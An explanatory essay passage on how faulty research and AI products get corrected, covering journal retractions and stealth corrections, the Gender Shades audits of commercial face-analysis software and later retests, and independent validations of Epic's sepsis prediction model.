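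Journals have a conflict of interest too, because a retraction amounts to admitting that their own formal review failed. *BJOG*, which published the women's health series, at first refused to investigate a trial of sildenafil in premature labour, but retracted it 21 months after the first complaint. Shivantha and colleagues would prefer a third party to assess complaints.

Editors have some good reasons for caution. The accused authors may be innocent or need time to find old data. COPE warns that sanctions can lead to legal claims over lost earnings or damaged reputations, and in some countries it may be illegal even to confirm that an investigation exists. The number of complaints is also a burden. Elsevier received 204 from Mol's group alone, and the *Journal of Maternal-Fetal and Neonatal Medicine* received 78.

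But these reasons don't explain why editors fail to keep critics informed. In *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry*, academics contacted six journals and a journalist contacted another six, asking about 23 suspect publications in total. Ten journals replied, with a median wait of 21 days from the first email. Three promised further contact, but none followed up within five months. The journalist didn't get faster answers than the academics. This doesn't contradict Brookes's finding that public criticism brought more corrective action than private complaints, because a journalist's email is still private, and 12 journals are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

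In 2025 COPE revised its advice on retractions. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should no longer let an unfinished institutional investigation or an uncooperative author delay a retraction. If a credible complaint will take several months to resolve, they should publish an expression of concern. This is a sensible compromise because it warns readers while still giving the authors time to defend themselves.

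The new guidelines set no deadline. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that cases vary too much in length to set one. Andrew Grey, one of the critics whose complaints about trials went unanswered, calls the advice on timing too vague and thinks a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision to retract. In 2023, a British parliamentary committee recommended that publishers assess complaints and respond within two months.

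### Reused images in studies of brain haemorrhage

René Aquarius, a researcher at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, and four colleagues wanted to know which treatments protect animals' brains after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Published experiments reported success with hundreds of compounds, yet doctors still have no effective treatment for the early brain injury that follows such a bleed. This seemed implausible, so the team checked the papers more closely and found the same images presented as the results of different experiments. They abandoned their original question and counted the faulty papers instead (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025, *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*).

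The researchers first inspected western blots by eye in a random sample of 80 articles. Checking all 608 articles this way would have taken too long, and people are bad at recognising an image from a different article. The team therefore ran the whole set through Imagetwin, which compares a paper's images with each other and with a database of about 75 million scientific images. They repeated the scans as the program improved, and finally used it to compare the 608 articles with one another. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 250 articles that looked suspicious and cleared seven, in some cases after hearing from authors or editors.

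The other 243 articles, 40% of the total, had problems, nearly all of them with images. This field is unusually bad. Elisabeth Bik and colleagues had found problematic figures in only 4% of more than 20,000 articles from 40 journals. In 133 of the haemorrhage papers, an image overlapped with one in a different article, which a referee who saw only one manuscript would have had little chance of noticing. But 102 papers had overlaps within a single figure, which an attentive referee might have spotted.

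Aquarius and colleagues were the first to flag 231 of the 243 papers (95.1%), even though some had been in print for over a decade. In PubPeer studies, journals issued notices for about a fifth of seriously criticised papers. This rate applies only to papers that somebody has already criticised, which were a small minority of the faulty papers in this field.

Aquarius posted the problems on PubPeer under his own name and also reported them to the journals or publishers, starting in August 2023. By July 30, 2025, journals had taken these actions:

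| Action | Papers | Of these, prompted by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 55 | 46 |
| Expression of concern | 7 | 7 |
| "Under investigation" notice on the website | 5 | 5 |
| Retraction | 19 | 16 |
| None | 157 | – |

Corrections outnumbered retractions by almost three to one, whereas the women's health series had 152 retractions and 6 corrections. The type of fault may explain the difference, since an author who used the wrong image can send the right one, if it exists, but a trial with invented patients can't be corrected.

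Journals can also easily close a case too early by accepting a new image. Aquarius and colleagues rechecked the 55 corrected papers and found new problems, or old ones that the correction hadn't fixed, in 9 of them. They regard all 243 papers as potential misconduct that needs a thorough investigation, because so many cases at so many institutions are unlikely to all be innocent mistakes. That is a good argument about the field as a whole, but an editor can't use it to determine whether the problems in a particular paper came from dishonesty or carelessness.

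### Stealth corrections

A new image appeared in one of the haemorrhage papers without any notice. The publisher added a notice months later, after the team complained. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "stealth correction" for changes like this, made to a published article with no correction note or other sign of the change. Stealth corrections are the journal equivalent of unannounced updates to AI systems.

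Retraction Watch's *'Stealth corrections'* (2024) recounts how Aquarius came across the practice in 2024. He noticed overlapping patterns in a figure from a 2016 paper in *Neuroscience Letters* and asked about them on PubPeer. An author promised to check the original data. A month later, the journal's website had a different figure and no notice of the change. Aquarius told Elsevier, the publisher, and in July the journal published a formal correction.

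A stealth correction is unfair to the critic as well as to readers. Someone who follows a PubPeer comment to the paper finds the corrected figure and may conclude that the commenter made a mistake. Anyone who read or cited the earlier version has no reason to check it again.

The 2024 paper lists 131 affected articles, but Retraction Watch notes that 76 of them came from one journal, the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*. *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026) adds another 32. The content had changed in eight of these, including three Elsevier papers with replaced images. Elsevier had said in 2024 that it does not correct articles without a formal notice. It retracted all three papers 4 to 12 months after critics noticed the replacements.

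Some other cases are more debatable. The publisher MDPI moved 16 articles out of special issues whose guest editor was also an author of the article. The Directory of Open Access Journals can remove a journal from its index if guest editors co-author too large a share of the papers in their own special issues, and moving papers out reduces that share. MDPI maintained that such a move needs no notice because it doesn't affect the scientific record. The move doesn't change the findings, but it makes it harder for readers to tell that an author was in charge of the issue.

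Nobody knows how common stealth corrections are. A critic needs a copy of the earlier version to prove one. Aquarius and colleagues found many of their cases by asking other critics or searching PubPeer for phrases such as "no erratum". Aquarius and colleagues want publishers to log every change in public. The psychologist Julia Rohrer, who was not involved, told Retraction Watch that she also wants a complete version history, but doesn't mind if journals make trivial changes without a notice, as one did when it added her missing middle initial.

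### Reviews attached to versions

Some publishers already keep a public version history. F1000Research publishes a paper after basic checks and only then invites referees. Their signed reports appear beside the version they read, with a verdict of "approved", "approved with reservations" or "not approved". If the authors revise the paper, the new version gets its own DOI, and the old one stays online with its reviews. The referees can then report on the new version.

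Since 2023, eLife has published the papers it sends to referees as "reviewed preprints", along with the reviews and a short assessment by the editors. The authors choose whether to revise, and can declare the paper final without answering the criticism.

Both publishers choose their referees, so the referees are not outside critics. But outsiders would benefit from the same arrangement, because a comment on version 1 remains accurate after version 2 appears. A version history also lets anyone count how often authors revise after a critical review. It can't show whether a revision solved the problem, though. The nine faulty corrections in the haemorrhage literature are a reason to have the original critic check the revision.

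### Can new research correct the old?

Even if journals never retracted anything, other scientists could still publish results that contradict the bad ones. Grimes (2024), in *Is biomedical research self-correcting?*, uses a mathematical model to examine when this would be enough. Let $x$ be the amount of spurious research on a topic and $y$ the amount of research that contradicts it. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = gx - dy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = ex.$$

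Spurious results lead to more spurious results at a rate $g$, because other groups pursue the same idea. After an initial delay, spurious results also lead to contrary papers at a rate $e$. Each contrary paper slows the spurious research by an amount $d$.

The three rates depend on how a field publishes. If $p$ is the number of papers a year, $B$ the share of published findings that are positive and $f$ the false positive rate, then $g = pBf$. Contrary papers report null results, meaning they find no effect. If researchers submit a share $s$ of their null results, then $e = p(1-B)(1-f)s$. The third rate is $d = kp$, where $k$ is the influence of a contrary paper compared with a spurious one.

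The spurious research dies out only if $4de > g^2$. (One sentence in Grimes's paper has the inequality the wrong way round.) Substituting the rates gives

$$4ks(1-B)(1-f) > B^2f^2.$$

The number of papers a year, $p$, cancels out. A busier field reaches its outcome sooner, but the outcome is the same.

In his main example, Grimes assumes that 95% of published findings are positive, that researchers submit half of their null results, and that $k$ is 0.6. With a false positive rate of 5% and no delay, correction takes five years and the field produces about four spurious papers. At 20%, it takes 16 years and about 292 spurious papers. Above roughly 23%, contrary papers never catch up.

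Delay does not affect whether a field can correct itself, but it greatly increases the number of spurious papers. At a false positive rate of 20%, waiting two years before the first contrary paper extends the process from 16 years to 18 and triples the number of spurious papers to about 917, because they multiply unopposed at the start. Ending publication bias, the preference for positive results, helps most. If researchers also submitted all their null results and gave them equal weight, a field could correct itself with a false positive rate of up to about 83%.

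These numbers are only illustrations, since Grimes did not fit the model to data from any real field. They also depend heavily on the assumptions. If $k$ is 0.3 instead of 0.6, for example, the highest false positive rate at which correction works falls from 23% to about 17%. Grimes also thinks the model is too optimistic in some ways. Scientists may hold on to a belief despite the evidence, and a refuted idea can survive in a subfield whose members mostly cite each other.

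The model does not include retractions or expressions of concern, so it gives no estimate of how much it would help if editors acted faster. Its result about delay suggests that an early warning would prevent far more wasted work than a late one. But even a prompt retraction would not completely stop a bad paper from spreading because, as Grimes notes, researchers keep citing retracted papers and rarely do so critically.

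## Face-analysis products tested before and after their makers updated them

Aquarius and colleagues checked the repairs made to corrected papers. Critics of an AI product can similarly check a repair by repeating their original test after the provider changes the product. Researchers did this with face-analysis software in 2018.

Face-analysis software performs several tasks that are easy to confuse. Face detection finds a face in an image. Gender classification labels the face male or female. Face recognition compares faces, either to confirm that two photographs show the same person or to search a database for a match. The 2018 researchers measured only gender classification, although much of the public worry was about police use of face recognition.

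Joy Buolamwini, who led the work, was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. According to the lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, she was building an art installation that used a commercial program to track users' heads when she noticed by chance that the program seemed biased. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, she describes software that failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

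### Portraits from six parliaments

Buolamwini and Gebru tested three gender classifiers in April and May 2017 and described the tests in *Gender Shades* (2018). Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold the classifiers to programmers through APIs. The paper lists Gebru's affiliation as Microsoft Research, so one of the two researchers worked for a company whose product they tested, but they ran the same images through all three classifiers.

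None of the companies' documentation gave error rates on existing gender tests, so buyers could not tell what formal review the products had passed. In 2015 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had compared gender classifiers on people from ten places, none of them in Africa or the Caribbean. NIST also released a face collection that year that was meant to be geographically diverse, but only 22 of its 500 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

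Buolamwini and Gebru made their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Parliamentarians are public figures, and their governments post the portraits under permissive licences. To get enough women, the researchers chose countries that rank high for the share of women in parliament: Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin. Three people labelled each portrait, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They labelled gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did.

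| Group | Portraits (approximate) | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

For women with the darkest skin, the error rate reached 47%, and random guessing would give 50%.

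A company that reported only the overall figure could have called any of these products 88 to 94% accurate, and a less balanced test set would have produced even higher figures. In NIST's collection, for example, 59% of the people were lighter-skinned men. If the error rate for each group stayed the same on that collection, IBM's overall error rate would fall from 12.1% to about 5%, and Microsoft's from 6.3% to about 2%. The rates would fall only because the test contained fewer people from the groups the software misclassified most often.

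Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at the South African portraits alone, which had good resolution and consistent lighting and showed people of both skin groups. The three products misclassified 24 to 36% of the darker-skinned women in this set and none of the lighter-skinned women. The set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so by the rule of three their true error rate could be as high as 11%, which is still less than half the lowest rate for darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not be the whole explanation, because the companies' training data may have lacked certain face shapes or hairstyles that are more common among people with darker skin.

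### Fifty-two days' notice

On December 19, 2017, the researchers sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times named the companies on February 9, 2018, and Buolamwini presented the results at a conference two weeks later. Computer-security researchers similarly tell a manufacturer about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, which gives the manufacturer time to fix the flaw without letting it block publication.

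All three companies released new versions. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. IBM replied early enough for Buolamwini to present the company's own results for its new version alongside hers for the old one.

### The second test

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test with the same portraits on August 21, 2018. They added Rekognition, which Amazon was promoting to police forces, and the product of Kairos, a small company whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first study.

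| Company | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Errors for everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Microsoft's product now misclassified about four darker-skinned women, and Amazon's misclassified about 85. All five products still made most of their errors on this group. Amazon's and Kairos's products misclassified no lighter-skinned men.

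The second test also provided a check on the providers' claims. Microsoft said in 2018 that it had cut errors for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. In Raji and Buolamwini's figures, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by a factor of 14, so the claim was roughly right. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, about a fifth of the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured.

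The two figures for IBM differ largely because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Suppose the software classifies 100 women and gets 17 wrong. If IBM discards the 40 least confident answers, including 15 of the errors, 2 errors remain among 60 answers, or 3.3%. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 100% for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 75% for darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would probably remove more answers about darker-skinned women than about any other group. IBM's 3.5% may be accurate for the answers it kept, but a customer who uses every answer will get far more errors.

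Raji and Buolamwini left out any face that the software failed to detect, so a product could miss a woman's face without adding to its error rate. Buolamwini had earlier put on a white mask because software failed to detect her own face.

### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the first study motivated the companies it named to fix their products. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates, which supports this. But face-analysis software was improving quickly anyway, and to isolate the effect of naming one would have to subtract the progress that unnamed companies made over the same period:

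$$\text{effect} = (N_{2017} - N_{2018}) - (U_{2017} - U_{2018}),$$

where $N$ is the average error rate for darker-skinned women among the named companies and $U$ the average among the unnamed ones. $N$ fell from 30.0% to 7.5%, or 22.5 points. $U_{2018}$ was 26.9%. Nobody measured $U_{2017}$, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can draw no conclusion about how fast Amazon and Kairos had improved.

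If the unnamed companies had also improved by 22.5 points, their average error rate in 2017 would have been 49.4%, about as bad as tossing a coin. None of the three products that Buolamwini and Gebru tested was nearly that bad on darker-skinned women as a whole, so progress across the industry seems unlikely to explain the entire difference.

Naming may not explain the rest, because there were only five companies and they differed in more than whether the first study named them. The results also depend on when each company updated its product. Microsoft and Face++ released their new versions only eight weeks before the second test, and Amazon made what it called significant improvements three months after it. A test in May 2018 would have included only IBM's update, and one in December might have shown a better Rekognition.

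In the World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018), Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, says the company had worked on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper. If so, IBM started around the middle of 2017, half a year before it received the paper. Puri also mentions half a million training images and a different neural network, which would be a lot to produce in 66 days, so his account is plausible even though companies often claim they were already working on a problem. He adds that IBM chose to address Buolamwini's questions, including her test. Her criticism may have had more effect on what IBM checked and when it released the model than on whether it built one.

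The comparison also can't separate the effect of publicity from that of private notice, as Brookes's study of journals could, because all three companies received a private warning before the press named them. Kairos was neither warned nor named, but its chief executive knew about the study and wrote an article about it, so some of the publicity reached it too. Regular tests before the notice, like those in a later 13-month audit of language models, would have shown whether the errors were already falling.

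### Fixing the test instead of the fault

A provider that knows the test can improve its score without improving the product much for people whose faces aren't in the test. Raji and Buolamwini say they had not shared the portraits with the public or any company before the second test. But the first paper explained how to assemble them, and the originals were on government websites. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, IBM and Microsoft followed the paper's guidelines and built similar sets of portraits. The two companies could therefore have tuned their classifiers on nearly the same faces.

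There is no evidence that the companies tuned their products to the test. Both credited broader training data, which should help with other faces too. But they didn't publish the data, and the second test can't show whether the products improved generally or only on official portraits of parliamentarians.

Testing the products on a second set of portraits that nobody outside the research team had seen could distinguish general improvement from improvement specific to the known set. For example, if a product's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 35% to 4% on the known set but only from 35% to 20% on the new one, about half of the 31-point improvement would be specific to the known set. Raji and Buolamwini suggest evaluating products on a separate, similarly balanced set as future work.

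A company may also fix only the task that critics measured. Better gender labels don't make face recognition more accurate, or even ensure that the software detects more faces. The fix can also cause harm, as Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn in their discussion of the ethics of auditing face products. In 2019 IBM released a collection of a million face images to help researchers make face analysis work for more people. According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), IBM's contact with Buolamwini had informed the project. IBM took the photographs from Flickr, where users had posted them under open licences without knowing that they would end up in a data set for face recognition.

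### Amazon's objections

In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, a manager in Amazon's cloud business, called the second study misleading. He objected mainly that Rekognition uses different technology to label gender and to recognise people, so errors in one can't measure errors in the other. ITIF, an American think tank, made a similar complaint in its *Note to Press* (2019) about the newspapers, which had written about police searches when the researchers had tested gender labels.

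Wood was right that a 31% error rate in gender classification doesn't mean that 31% of police matches are wrong. Buolamwini replied that all software that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use gender to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. A group of 26 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business, also defended the study. They argued that bias in one system is a reason to worry about the other. Their argument is a good reason to test face recognition for bias, but it doesn't replace that testing.

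Wood also complained that the researchers hadn't stated a confidence threshold. Amazon recommended that police use a threshold of 99%. But a sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition told the website Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later explained that it used the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

His third objection was that the researchers had tested an outdated version. Amazon had since run its own test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender labels. A test of that size would easily have revealed an error rate near 31% in one group. Amazon may have fixed the fault in November, before the study appeared in January 2019. Or it may have tested people with lighter skin than those in the study, since ethnicity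 is a poor guide to skin colour and many African Americans have lighter skin than the Senegalese members of parliament. Amazon did not publish its error rates or images, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. Buolamwini pointed out that customers sometimes keep using older versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one.

Wood reported a recognition test in which Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and got no false matches at the 99% threshold. He did not say how many portraits Amazon used or how often the software missed true matches, which a stricter threshold usually makes more common.

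### The products' withdrawal, and tests of face recognition since

In June 2020, during protests for racial equality across the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market and shut down its API. Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police until a federal law regulated it. Campaigners had often cited *Gender Shades* when demanding such limits, but it is hard to separate the study's influence from that of the protests. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw gender prediction from its face software. Nobody can now repeat the 2017 test on the IBM service, and most customers can no longer get the Microsoft feature.

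Official tests since then have mostly covered face recognition. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms from most of the industry. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. False matches were often most common for African American women. The groups with the worst results overlap with those in *Gender Shades*, but that paper measured how often classifiers got a person's gender wrong, whereas a false match mistakes one person for another, possibly a suspect. NIST has since made the study an ongoing test and publishes each algorithm's false-match rates by sex, age and region of birth. The rates still differ between groups, and the size of the gap varies widely between algorithms.

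Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police used to search the national database of custody photographs, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The laboratory searched for people who were not in the database and counted how often the software suggested a match anyway. At a low match threshold, it did so in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. By then the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm, which the laboratory had also tested. The laboratory found that police could run the replacement at settings where the differences between groups were not significant.

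## A hospital sepsis alarm tested by its users' own researchers

Anyone with a set of labelled photographs can test face-analysis software, but software that predicts illness is harder to test because the tester needs its predictions, the patients' records and the patients' outcomes. Hospitals have all of these, and the most useful criticism of the Epic Sepsis Model has come from researchers at hospitals that used it.

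Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It accounts for about one in three American hospital deaths, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes.

Epic sells the software in which many American hospitals keep their patient records. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a risk. The inputs include age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. By 2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according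 to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

### What hospitals knew when they switched it on

Epic built and tested the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems. It reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. To understand this measure, pick one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, both at random. The AUC is the chance that the model gave the first patient the higher score, with ties counting as half:

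$$\text{AUC} = P(X_{\text{sepsis}} > X_{\text{no sepsis}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X_{\text{sepsis}} = X_{\text{no sepsis}}).$$

A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The AUC doesn't depend on where a hospital sets its alert threshold, and it doesn't measure how many alerts will be false.

Customers had little other information about how well the model worked. The researchers who later tested it complained of "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic answered that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs (MedCity News, 2021). But a hospital can't tell from the formula how well the model will work on its own patients.

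No regulator had reviewed the model as a medical device either. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can check the basis for the advice themselves. For years it was unclear which software was exempt. In 2022 the FDA published guidance that listed sepsis alarm software as an example of a device, but by then hospitals had been using Epic's model for four years. Another company did take a sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, through FDA review. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.81 for it in external validation, which is a test on patients whose data was not used to build the model. Such a test is more convincing when people independent of the developer run it.

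### The test at Michigan Medicine

In June 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours.

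The AUC was 0.63. At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. For 1,000 hospital stays, this works out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alarm for each patient. They would also have to find the 44 cases the alarm missed.

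Clinicians would have learned nothing new from many of the 22 correct alarms. They had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the 843 stays, a proportion equal to about 5 of the 22. By that count, the model raised 38 alarms for every patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

### Why Epic's figure was so much higher

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had trained its model on billing codes, which hospitals enter when they charge for treatment. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had in effect built the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed may have no billing code for it, so failing to flag her would not count as an error under Epic's definition.

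The choice of sepsis definition alone can change a model's test results considerably. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the model's second version on 198,494 hospital visits using three standard definitions. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94.

The original model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a comparison of nine hospitals described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This is plausible, since very ill patients often have abnormal test results without having sepsis. A large university hospital like Michigan's has many such patients.

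Another problem is that the model's inputs include antibiotics. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order enters the record, and the patient's score rises. If a test includes scores from after that order, the model gets credit for the doctor's suspicion. Statisticians call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. The Michigan team excluded scores from after sepsis began, but doctors often start treatment before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

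### Counting only predictions made before treatment

Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, therefore tested three sets of the model's predictions from 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which helps detect poor blood flow) as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
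|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the patient met the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all the patients had sepsis, a nurse who picked patients at random would have been correct about as often as the model was before treatment began.

Label leakage may not explain the whole drop. Early in a stay the record contains less information, which makes prediction harder for any model. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so perhaps 60% of the drop in Epic's model came from having less information.

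Length of stay may also have lowered the model's AUC. Each patient's result was the highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, whereas the others stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours, so those without sepsis probably had many more chances to get a high score by accident. This might be why the AUC was slightly worse than guessing. It doesn't make the model a better early warning, though, because hospitals also have to deal with the false alarms from those long stays.

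### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the 2021 study left out the analysis and fine-tuning that hospitals should do before using the model, and that the threshold flagged too many patients. TechTarget, a technology news site, quoted the company as saying the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

The complaint about the threshold is weak. A committee at the hospital had chosen 6, and Epic recommended between 5 and 8, according to Kamran and colleagues. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. Changing the threshold also can't improve the AUC. The first version's weights were fixed, so a hospital could adjust the threshold and its own procedures but couldn't fine-tune the model's predictions.

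The 183 patients, who come from the Michigan team's own data, are a better argument for the alarm. Finding them could justify many false alarms if each check is quick and staff continue to take the alarms seriously. The study didn't measure how long staff would do so, because it left out patients whose scores could trigger alerts.

Other defenders also argued that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, a commentary by people who had introduced the model at their own hospital, points out that an early warning system is meant to assist clinicians, not replace them, so a test of the model alone can't show what it does for patients. A randomised trial of about 600 emergency patients supports this view, since patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists received the alarm. A mediocre alarm may therefore be useful if the hospital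 arranges for someone to act on it.

Epic also cited evidence of lower mortality at another health system, in a group of about 11,500 patients. A before-and-after study of that size, published in 2023, found that the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after staff began to receive alerts. Dutta and colleagues warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff watching for sepsis also diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients will fall even if the alarm prevents no deaths. The study reported an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range, as one would expect from a test that also used codes to define sepsis.

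### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan study. It replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the ones before. It also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Hospitals can now retrain the model on their own patients. The inputs still include medication, so label leakage remains possible.

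The most thorough test so far comes from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong also led the 2021 study. The team ran both versions on the same patients across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version was better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set so each version caught 60% of cases, 13 to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14% for the old one.

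Dutta and colleagues tested a retrained copy at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the standard copy without retraining at three Boston-area hospitals. All the alarms in this table are set to catch about 60% of cases.

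| Health system | Retrained locally | Visits | AUC | Score that triggers the alarm | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | yes | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | yes | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | yes | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | yes | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | yes | 198,494 | 0.89 | not reported | 20% |
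| Tufts Medicine | no | 31,951 | 0.86 | 25 | 14.5% |

These AUCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported to Wong and colleagues for the new version, so this time the outside tests roughly confirmed the developer's claim.

These figures are not comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the newer studies include emergency patients who went home the same day, and it is easy to give a low score to someone with a sprained ankle. Such visits made up 68% of the total at Mass General Brigham. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. The comparison of both versions on the same patients is much better evidence of progress.

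Michigan's figures also leave out 30% of the sepsis cases. These patients met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, when Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores if the patient has no blood count yet. With them included, the alarm caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. No alarm could have given much warning of sepsis already present on arrival, but a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would be expecting too much.

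### Does the new version still copy the doctors?

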